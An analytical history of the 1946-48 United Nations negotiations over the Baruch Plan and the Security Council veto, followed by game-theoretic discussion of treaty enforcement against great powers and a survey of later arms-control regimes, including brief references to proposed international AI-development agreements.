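Gromyko spoke first when the Commission met on 30 December. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations, he objected that the report did not place the control system inside the Security Council, that its passages on the veto amounted to a revision of the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. He said he objected to the substance of the veto clause as well as its wording, and that the Commission should delete it. He then asked to go through Baruch's proposals item by item, which the Australians pointed out would discard the previous two weeks' work.

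He also repeated Molotov's concession in more definite terms, saying it was "indisputable" that control and inspection bodies should work by their own rules, with majority decisions "in appropriate cases". The Soviet Union put these words into an amendment in 1947, and the historian Bechhoefer later thought the Americans should have followed them up then. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, had already reported them from the meeting in December. Baruch, who was still the American representative, was in the room and could have followed them up himself, but did not.

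Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, said he had wondered whether different wording might have won everyone's acceptance, but he would support the report because Gromyko opposed even the principle. The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately, then dropped the idea. A separate vote would have made Gromyko say whether he accepted everything else, including an international agency that managed the plants, and the argument over how much the clause mattered would be much shorter. Oskar Lange of Poland looked for ways to reach unanimity. The Australians suggested that the two dissatisfied members could abstain and note the passages they objected to.

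Baruch moved in the morning that the Commission adopt the report, and after lunch the Americans pressed for a vote. At 3.27 p.m. the Commission adopted it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Commission's chairman sent the report to the Security Council the next day, 31 December, which is probably why some accounts, including OSTI's *International Control*, give that as the date of the vote.

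Kihss was wrong to report that the veto over punishments was the only major point of disagreement, though the debate naturally gave that impression. Gromyko had raised two other objections the same morning. He had taken no part in the discussions since 17 December, when he said he needed more time to study the proposals, and the Commission had been recording his silence on ownership and management as something close to consent.

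### February and March 1947

Gromyko gave his fullest defence of the veto after Baruch had resigned. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), on 14 February, he said that violators "should not be left unpunished" and that he had heard no one argue otherwise. For him, the question was whether the Council would punish them in accordance with the Charter or in violation of it. He dismissed as groundless the claim that unanimity might prevent action against a violator, and suggested that only naive people would believe it. But he did not explain how the Council would act against a violator that voted no.

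He was more persuasive about what the clause implied. Abandoning unanimity, he said, meant assuming from the start that the great powers would be the first to break the rules. That was the assumption, because small states lacked the industry to build a bomb quickly and the Council could already coerce them. Eleven days later the Colombian delegate, Zuleta Angel, made the same observation but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that if an accused state or its protector could block punishment, the system would work only against the countries least likely to succeed in making atomic weapons.

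The new American representative, Warren Austin, welcomed the speech. He said that if everyone agreed on punishment, the dispute was a legal one about whether the Charter allowed effective safeguards that did not depend solely on the Security Council. This formula was more flexible than any Baruch had used, because it raised the possibility of enforcement outside the Council instead of focusing on who could vote within it, but nobody developed it.

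On 18 February Gromyko submitted twelve amendments to the Commission's report. One deleted the veto clause. Another, to general surprise, called for an international body to inspect, supervise and manage all existing plants that produced atomic materials, as soon as the treaty came into force. He let the report's other references to management stand. For about two weeks it looked as though the Soviet Union might accept much of the Authority if the other governments gave up the veto clause.

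On 5 March 1947 Gromyko attacked international management as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and as a scheme for American capitalists to dominate the Soviet economy. Ten days later he submitted a revision of his own amendment on the subject. Shils supposes that new instructions had come from Moscow. The February offer had conceded little, because the only large plants were American and international managers would have gone to Tennessee and Washington State first.

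The Soviet Union presented its own control plan on 11 June 1947. Inspectors would visit declared plants periodically and could investigate elsewhere if they had grounds for suspicion. They would check governments' accounts of their nuclear material, and the control commission would send recommendations to the Security Council. Nations would continue to own and run their mines and reactors. The consultants had considered and rejected this kind of scheme early in 1946. The plan left the veto in place, so a permanent member could still have blocked any recommendation to punish it.

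### The veto of 22 June 1948

The Commission adopted a second report in September 1947, over Soviet opposition, and in May 1948 it told the Council that further discussion was useless. The Americans then arranged a last debate. The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948) instructed Austin to complete it before July, when the Ukrainian delegate would take the chair, followed by the Soviet delegate. The debate was chiefly meant to show the world that the majority's plan was sound and the Soviet one inadequate. Austin was to propose that the Council approve the Commission's findings. If the Soviet Union unexpectedly voted in favour, he was to seek an adjournment and ask for instructions.

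On 22 June nine members voted for the resolution and two, the Soviet Union and the Ukraine, voted against, so it failed because of the Soviet veto. The Canadians immediately introduced a shorter resolution that only sent the reports to the General Assembly. The Americans had planned for this as well. They would treat the second resolution as procedural and try to avoid a separate vote on whether it was, since the Soviet Union could have vetoed that. In the end the Soviet and Ukrainian delegates abstained, and the resolution passed by nine votes to none.

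The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving a plan for control. No treaty existed for anyone to violate, and the talks had already stopped. In November the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by a large margin, but this had no practical effect either.

### How much did the clause matter?

Those who think the veto demand did serious damage can point out that Gromyko attacked it before any other feature of the American plan, and kept attacking it after he had modified his position on almost everything else. The Soviet Union also had a serious reason to object. It could usually count on only one other vote in the Council, and editorial commentary on Molotov's telegram of November 1946 describes it as often outnumbered both there and in the Assembly. Americans could call the veto an abuse because they seldom needed it, whereas the Soviet government relied on the unanimity rule to belong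 safely to the organisation.

Shils argues that the Americans could also have ended this disagreement by being more conciliatory, and would have given up little. Like Acheson, he expected threatened states to fight over a grave violation whatever the Council did. Removing the veto would not have stopped members from making deals with one another, or a violator from threatening or courting the undecided ones. He concedes that the Soviet Union might have refused effective control anyway, but the Americans never offered to trade the clause away, so they never found out. Wallace's attack in September 1946 made an offer harder, since accepting his advice would have humiliated the people he had criticised. Baruch's departure created a new chance, but Gromyko's outburst in March 1947 ruined it.

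The case that the veto demand played only a small part in the plan's failure rests on the other things the Soviet government refused. The closest thing to a test came in February 1947, when the Soviet delegation drafted amendments that removed the veto clause from the Commission's plan. Within a month, Moscow had repudiated the part of this amended version that dealt with management. In June 1947 the Soviet Union submitted its own proposals, in which it was free to describe the system it wanted. It left out ownership and management, and would not commit itself to continuous inspection, which it rejected outright in 1948. In October 1946, Gromyko had told colleagues who asked about an international survey of uranium deposits that national control would be sufficient.

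The two governments were just as far apart on who should disarm first. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would destroy all atomic bombs within ninety days, and it refused to make this conditional on a control treaty. The United States would give up its bombs only as a working control system came into operation. The Soviet timetable would have required the Americans to disarm in return for only a promise, and the American timetable would have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb while the United States still had some. Shils criticises the Americans for never working out a compressed timetable that might have reduced the fears on both sides. This dispute was separate from the one over the veto. In August 1947 the Commission's working committee listed five outstanding differences: the veto on sanctions, safeguards, the number of treaties, the sequence of stages and research on atomic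 weapons.

The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, under a crash programme Stalin had ordered in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. On 25 December 1946, while delegates in New York were arguing over the wording of the veto clause, Soviet physicists in Moscow started their first reactor. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to hand this work over to the Authority's international staff. Oppenheimer had told Baruch in April 1946, before anyone had added a penalty clause, that the scheme was incompatible with the existing Soviet system.

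The second case is much stronger. A treaty that put Soviet mines and reactors under foreign management would very probably have failed even if no one had mentioned the veto, and the February amendments are hard to explain otherwise. It is somewhat more plausible that the veto demand prevented a lesser agreement, with national ownership, a ban on weapons and regular inspection. But the Americans had rejected that kind of inspection as inadequate before Baruch's appointment, and dropping the demand would not have changed their minds. The demand did real harm, though far too little to sink the plan. It delayed the point at which the Soviet Union had to explain its other objections, gave the first summer of talks a subject on which neither side could move, and annoyed allies whose support the Americans wanted.

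### What the Soviet documents can settle

Western observers in 1948 had to guess at Soviet motives. The Soviet Union was running a crash programme to build the bomb, so Shils was wrong to think its leaders had treated the weapon as a relatively minor matter, partly because pride and suspicion kept them from believing American accounts of it. The archives give more support to his claim that the delegates were evasive because their superiors in Moscow were confused. Skobel'tsyn, a member of the delegation, was complaining about much the same thing. By the last three months of 1946, however, Stalin and Molotov were settling the wording of Soviet proposals together, point by point.

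The Wilson Center cautions that such attention does not mean Soviet leaders thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin wanted to build his own bomb and to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Criticising Baruch's plan while offering a reasoned alternative made sense for both purposes. His remark that atomic control should be constant fits this reading, but it fits a sincere interest in some form of control equally well. Gromyko, who knew Stalin and had conducted the negotiations, said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. His opinion carries considerable weight, but he was speaking from memory and did not claim that Stalin had told him so.

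Most of the published cables date from October to December 1946. They show what Stalin approved after the two sides had taken their positions, but much less about how the Soviet government decided on its first answer in June or its rejection of the Authority in July. Earlier documents might show whether anyone in Moscow considered accepting international management in return for keeping the veto, but not how Stalin would have answered an American offer on those terms, because he never received one.

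## When is a threat to punish a great power credible?

Baruch wanted rules that would let the Security Council punish a great power. Acheson doubted that other governments would carry out the punishment, whatever the rules. A government thinking of seizing a plutonium plant would have had to estimate how likely it was that the Council could order punishment and how likely it was that other governments would carry it out, then combine the two estimates.

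### Permission and willingness

In the simplest model, a government keeps an agreement if

p × L ≥ G

where G is what it would gain by cheating, L is what punishment would cost it, and p is the chance that punishment follows. The estimates that matter are the would-be violator's own. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) uses much the same ingredients to judge what surprise inspections are worth, combining the chance of detection with the value the evader puts on evading. Detection would not have been the difficulty if a government had openly seized one of the Authority's plants. For a violation that everyone can see, p depends on two other things:

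p = q × r

Here q is the chance that the procedure allows the punishment, and r is the chance that other governments will inflict it once they are allowed to. The veto made q roughly zero for any Council action against a permanent member, and Baruch wanted to raise it to one. Acheson's claim that no sanction is automatic was about r.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that the violator gains 20 by cheating. It would lose 100 in a war, but the other governments are so reluctant to fight that r is only 0.05. It would lose 40 from a milder penalty, such as a trade embargo, and for this penalty r is 0.7.

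| Penalty | Cost to the violator (L) | Willingness (r) | Expected loss with the veto (q = 0) | Expected loss without it (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |
| Milder penalty | 40 | 0.7 | 0 | 28 |

Removing the veto raises only q. This makes the milder penalty a sufficient deterrent, because 28 is more than 20. The threat of war would still fail unless r rose to 0.2, four times its assumed level. The veto therefore matters when other governments are willing to act but the rules stop them.

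Baruch had war in mind as the punishment, but governments are most willing to impose milder penalties, many of which never needed the Council's permission. A Council decision could still order reluctant members to join an embargo, though that is a much smaller benefit than the one Baruch promised.

In practice q and r are not fully independent. A Council vote might persuade some neutral governments to help, as Baruch's staff believed. If the vote doubled the willingness to fight, from 0.05 to 0.1, the expected loss from war would be 10, still only half the gain.

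### Iklé's question

When arms-control negotiators were mostly occupied with inspection, Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the American arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further.

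Fred Iklé developed the argument in January 1961 in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "After Detection—What?", which was mainly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The injured government might also have other policies towards the violator that it did not want to disrupt.

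Iklé thought that merely restoring the military balance was a poor deterrent. If the other countries responded, the violator would lose only what it had gained by cheating, and if they failed to notice or to act, it would keep those gains. It could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", so any chance of escape made cheating worth a try. Iklé therefore wanted the injured countries to show in advance that they would go further, paying for a larger military build-up and accepting the risk of a sharper arms race. He called this a "double sacrifice" and doubted that they would make it.

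But the violator comes out even only when compared with never having had a treaty. If the treaty was worth a good deal to it, the treaty's collapse is itself a punishment, and the other side can inflict it without anyone's permission.

### What makes governments willing

The willingness to punish depends partly on who is in danger. Roberts observed that by 2001, Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members had shown little interest in doing the same with Iraq. Governments that do not want to act can also dispute the evidence, which is often more convenient than refusing outright.

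A great power that seized an atomic plant would have alarmed far more countries than North Korea did. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on restraining advanced AI, makes a related argument: leaders might hesitate to use military force against a violator, but if they were worried enough to restrain their own programmes, they would probably be worried enough to enforce the restraint on others. This is plausible for sanctions but less convincing for war with a great power, which a government may fear more than the weapon itself.

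Each government's willingness to punish also depends on what it expects the others to do. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models NATO members deciding whether to act against the United States, their strongest ally, if it tried to coerce Denmark over Greenland. Acting without the others is risky for a member, but staying out while they act damages its reputation. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, in which either everyone enforces or no one does. Enforcement succeeds if enough members believe that the others will join. Acting against the United States is difficult because the members normally rely on it for enforcement.

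This is a better defence of Baruch's demand than the one he gave. If every government would join as long as the others did, a clear rule and a vote that no state could veto could give them the confidence to act together, so waiving the veto would raise r as well as q. But the argument fails if most governments would prefer to stay out of a war with the Soviet Union whatever the others did, and Acheson thought the prospect of that war was the whole problem.

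### Punishment by ending the agreement

Two rivals can sometimes hold each other to an agreement without any outside enforcer. The standard model is a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating in any single round, but both do worse if both cheat. The model uses three payoffs for each round:

- T, the temptation, is what a state gets by cheating while the other complies.
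- R, the reward, is what each gets when both comply.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when neither complies.

A fourth quantity, the discount factor δ, is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if the state is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last.

Suppose that each side complies until the other cheats and then never complies again. A state that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Compliance is at least as good if

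δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. A state will keep the agreement if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

This kind of punishment is attractive because the injured state usually wants to carry it out. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out when that is true for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. A country that discovers the other is secretly advancing restarts its own programme if the strategic position it can recover is worth more than the added cost and danger of a race. The paper's illustrative values for these are 1.2 and 0.8, so the threat is credible. No one has to make Iklé's double sacrifice, because both countries prefer the pause to the race and the violator loses by ending it.

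If a government would do as well without the agreement as with it, R is no higher than P, and no amount of patience is enough. This may well have been true of the Soviet Union in 1946, which had its own bomb programme under way.

Patience can also make agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. If they expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms. The American and Soviet quarrel over who should disarm first was a dispute of this kind.

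### When one violation is enough

The repeated game assumes that the others can always punish a violator in a later round. That assumption fails if the violation brings lasting dominance. Suppose that after cheating the violator is strong enough to get 5 in every later round, instead of being pushed down to 2. Replacing P with 5 raises the threshold to 0.8. If the violator can get 6 or more, at least what it got by complying, it will cheat at any discount factor below 1. If it can get 10 in every later round, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government puts more weight on its future years of dominance.

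When a violation could bring a decisive advantage, punishment can work only if it comes before the violator gains that advantage. Warning time must be longer than response time, which includes detecting the violation, deciding what to do and doing it. Baruch feared that a violator would have a decisive weapon before the other governments had finished arguing. Fixing the penalties in advance would have cut the time they needed to decide, but not the time they needed to mobilise.

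A few bombs would probably not have brought lasting dominance. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and could not make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. The consultants' plan to spread the Authority's plants among nations would also have let other nations respond to a violation by arming themselves, which is the ordinary punishment in a repeated game. But this would have helped only if the violator could not use its first bombs to stop the others from catching up.

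Gan shows how the available time can shrink even while everyone complies. In the model, two countries freeze their AI capabilities with one of them behind, but both keep acquiring computing power. The country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after a year of compliance, and 5.74 months after two years. If it began to cheat after the first year, discovery ten months later would come too late, although the same delay would have been short enough at the start.

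A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring exceeds the agreement's value to the parties. In the example this happens after 18.9 months. Deterrence at the start requires only about a 32 per cent chance of catching a violator in time, because the violator also stands to lose the benefits of the agreement. But at that detection rate an attempt would succeed about 68 per cent of the time, which is too often if a single success is catastrophic.

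These results depend on assumed payoffs and on the assumption that being overtaken is decisive. In the same calibration, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while its rival cheats is overtaken for a time but still reaches the final level of capability first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if computer hardware could report compliance almost immediately, a violator would have to complete its decisive move extremely fast, perhaps within hours.

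### Do most treaties need punishment at all?

Many international lawyers think this reasoning exaggerates the importance of threats. The best-known version of their case is *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), which argues that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate terms that suit their interests, officials follow established rules because reconsidering every decision takes time and effort, and states feel some obligation to keep their promises. Chayes and Chayes add that because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, governments seldom use them.

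They did not claim to have proved this. They wrote that no one could devise a sensible count of how often states comply, and they defended their assumption as useful for finding ways to improve compliance. Their evidence was about the causes of violations. Many treaties are ambiguous, some governments lack the means to carry them out, and large social or economic changes take time. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covers. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help, and threatening them would not have produced the data.

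Chayes and Chayes accepted that security treaties call for stricter compliance because more is at stake, but they thought governments tolerate some violations even there. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the United States complained for years without leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on the outcome, which was a mild and credible penalty. Chayes and Chayes themselves thought the violations Washington alleged did not threaten its security, so the case is a poor guide to a violation that could decide a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of AI agreements where one side might gain a decisive advantage, arguing that enforcement would have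 to be very strong and might have to react to rather small deviations.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the main reply. They accepted that compliance was generally good and enforcement rare, but thought this proved very little, because states choose which treaties to sign. Governments that cannot or will not enforce a demanding treaty may settle for one that requires roughly what they would have done anyway, and compliance would then be high even without enforcement.

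George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom called the distance between what a treaty requires and what states would otherwise do its "depth". A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a heavier punishment. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains by cheating, but the punishment does not have to match the harm done to others. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent and a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever can support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

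Downs and colleagues found that several celebrated arms treaties were shallow. The Soviet–American SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missile launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The START treaty of 1991 fits their argument less well, since it cut warheads by about 40 per cent without any provision for enforcement. They answered that the Soviet system against whose behaviour the cuts would be measured no longer existed, so the treaty may have been less deep than it looked. This answer has some merit, but critics could fairly object that almost any deep treaty without enforcement can be explained away in the same way.

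The trade evidence bears on the veto. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling against it or the retaliation that would follow. When governments agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they reversed the rule, so that the World Trade Organization would authorise retaliation unless every member objected. Removing the veto made sense here because governments were willing to raise tariffs on one another. The United States had threatened or imposed retaliation in half of the cases it brought between 1974 and 1994. A great power could still obstruct the reformed system. The United States refused to approve new judges, and from December 2019 the appeals body could not hear cases, so a losing government could again block a ruling by appealing.

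The best example of a penalty that is easy to impose and painful to suffer is the detention of oil tankers. For more than two decades, tankers regularly exceeded the legal limits on discharging oil at sea. From 1978 governments required special ballast tanks instead, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. But enforcing this rule did not require port officials to confront a great power's army. The violators of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 were great powers. Japan broke the treaty's limits deliberately and often secretly. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about.

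The Baruch Plan was a very deep treaty by this measure, since it would have taken mines, reactors and research out of national hands. If Downs and colleagues are right, it needed an unusually strong punishment, but the stronger the punishment, the less likely governments are to inflict it on a great power. A shallower treaty would have needed less enforcement but given less protection.

Later statistical work gives Downs and colleagues some support. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises their 2022 review of 224 studies, which found that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. In other fields, enforcement provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice associated with better results, while transparency, oversight and complaint procedures were not. The finding counts against relying on openness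 alone. But it does not prove that adding a penalty clause makes governments more willing to act, because they may write penalties into a treaty when they are already prepared to use them. The review also left out two-country treaties, which include most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow.

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is monitoring, which comes before punishment. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. This makes weak punishment a more serious problem. A heavy penalty can make up for patchy detection, but if only mild penalties are credible, detection has to be nearly certain, and that requires the intrusive inspection a rival has most reason to fear. In 1946, foreign staff surveying Soviet mines and factories could also have given their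 locations to American bomber crews.

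## How have later agreements dealt with violators that hold a veto?

Since 1946 no major arms treaty has required a permanent member of the Security Council to give up its veto over its own punishment. Negotiators have had more success in keeping the veto out of decisions about whether a violation took place. Molotov had already conceded in December 1946 that the veto should not apply to the inspectors' work. Under later agreements, a permanent member may therefore be unable to block a finding that it committed a violation but still able to block the punishment.

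| Agreement | Who finds a violation | Who punishes it | Can a permanent member block the finding? | Can it block the punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (for states without nuclear weapons) | Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, by vote | Security Council | No | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Security Council, if a government complains | Security Council | Yes | Yes |
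| Chemical Weapons Convention | The treaty organisation's staff, under a mandate from its members | The members, by suspending rights; the Security Council, by sanctions or force | No | Only in the Council |
| Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow | Each side | Each side | No | No |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Any government taking part | Old UN sanctions return unless the Council votes otherwise | No | No, but it can hamper enforcement |

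### An exemption for the five

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and all other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified as nuclear-weapon states. Since 1971, when the Beijing government took over China's seat at the United Nations, the same five governments have been the permanent members of the Security Council, so the treaty's stricter rules apply only to states without a veto.

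The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to other states and requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. It sets no deadline, does not require them to admit inspectors, and appoints no one to judge whether they are negotiating in good faith. Each has voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspection. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, asked the International Court of Justice to rule on the duty to negotiate. It accused all nine nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and of those only Britain belonged to the treaty. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight on whether there was a legal dispute with Britain, and the president's casting vote ended the case before the Court had considered whether Britain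 had negotiated in good faith.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether all the other members comply. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes its board of 35 governments. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear industries, and the agency's members elect the other 22. No government has a veto on the board, but the agency can do little about a violation except refer it to the Security Council, where the veto applies. The results of these referrals have depended on whether a permanent member wanted to protect the accused.

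In February 2006 the IAEA board voted by 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council then told Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, and passed a succession of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not. In June 2011 the board reported Syria for secretly building what was very probably a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council did nothing.

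North Korea's case shows how slow referral can be even when the Council eventually acts. The board reported the country to the Council in 1993. The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear device. Baruch had worried about losing only a few months to debate. China's opposition and a 1994 American deal with North Korea both contributed to the delay.

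### A complaint to the Security Council

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids all its parties, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, to develop or keep biological weapons. But it has no inspectors. A government that believes another has broken the convention may complain to the Council, and all the parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. A permanent member can therefore veto the investigation as well as the punishment.

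The Soviet Union was one of the three sponsors and official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, but greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980 but never took a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an inquiry.

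The veto was only one reason for the silence. In 1980 the Americans had strong suspicions but could not prove them. They had much better evidence after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments still raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to weaken him or upset other arms negotiations. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Wasil and colleagues point out that defectors exposed the programme and that the convention had no means of detecting it. They also note that the United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect commercial secrets.

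Russia was the first government to use the complaint procedure. In October 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. The UN's disarmament chief had told the Council that she knew of no such programme. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the inquiry, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal had only two votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto.

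The complaint was weak, but the procedure would have treated a strong one the same way. The United States, one of the accused, voted on whether it should be investigated. Russia could reasonably have argued that the United States had to abstain, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, and an inquiry is part of that process. But the Council has largely ignored this rule for decades.

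### Findings by majority vote

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gave more power to a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If one member demands a surprise inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither government may vote. This is close to the veto-free inspection that Molotov accepted in 1946. No government requested a surprise inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because finding nothing would have embarrassed the government that demanded it.

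Syria, which Russia protected, tested the Chemical Weapons Convention instead. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, Russia and the United States pressed the Syrian government to join the convention and surrender its chemical weapons. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the arrangement that September and decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria did not comply. With that vote, Russia agreed to punishment in advance, much as Baruch had wanted governments to do.

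The Council would still need a further resolution to choose the measures. In 2015 it unanimously set up a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The inquiry found that government forces had used chlorine. When Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions in February 2017, nine members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Russia said the evidence was not good enough. The 2013 decision had not obliged Russia to accept anyone else's finding, so it could call for punishment in general and still refuse it in this case.

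Russia then ended the inquiry by vetoing three resolutions in October and November 2017 that would have extended it. Between the first two vetoes, the inquiry blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April.

Governments that wanted the work to continue took it to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. On 27 June 2018, a special conference of the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The staff could also help any other member that asked who was behind an attack on its territory. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign responsibility. The convention does not expressly give the staff this task, so the objection had some basis. But naming a perpetrator does not compel anyone to act, and the conference has wide powers to promote compliance.

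In April 2020 the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. A year later the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote or hold office in the organisation. The convention also lets members recommend collective measures and report grave cases to the United Nations, but compulsory sanctions would again have required the Council's approval. Russia's veto blocked punishment by the Council, but the United States fired missiles at Syria without the Council's authority in April 2017, and did so again with Britain and France a year later.

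Russia has also been accused. In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it. Ukraine has sent the OPCW samples from the front that contained a riot-control agent, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare. The organisation's experts again reported on the chemical without assigning blame.

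Russia's most visible loss has been its seat on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). On 29 November 2023 it stood for re-election and lost for the first time since the organisation began its work. Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine took the seats available to Eastern Europe. Many governments evidently meant the vote as a rebuke, though it was not a formal penalty, and Russia remained a member of the OPCW with a vote in its conference. A majority can deny a permanent member of the Security Council a seat in this way without the Security Council's approval, but the loss was far too small to outweigh any serious military advantage.

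### Rivals without a judge

The United States and the Soviet Union left the Security Council out of their missile treaties. Each watched the other, mostly by satellite, and they discussed complaints in joint commissions that could decide nothing unless both agreed. Each government decided for itself whether the other had broken the treaty and how to respond, so there was no collective decision to veto.

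The Krasnoyarsk radar is the most encouraging case. American satellites spotted it in 1983, deep inside Siberia, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet government maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space until the autumn of 1989, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it plainly violated the treaty. American pressure took six years to work, and it succeeded largely because the Soviet Union had come to want further arms agreements.

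The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and meetings of its joint commission in 2016 and 2017 did not resolve the dispute. By late 2018, according to the United States, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a type of missile the treaty had banned.

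This is close to what Fred Iklé had expected in 1961. For about five years Russia benefited from violating the treaty while the United States kept to it. Russia then lost the benefit of American restraint but kept its missiles. The Americans had another reason to leave, since China had never been bound by the treaty and was building many missiles in the same range. Withdrawal was easy for them partly because they no longer valued the treaty very much. It was a mild punishment for Russia because Russia, which had complained about the treaty since the 2000s, didn't value it very much either.

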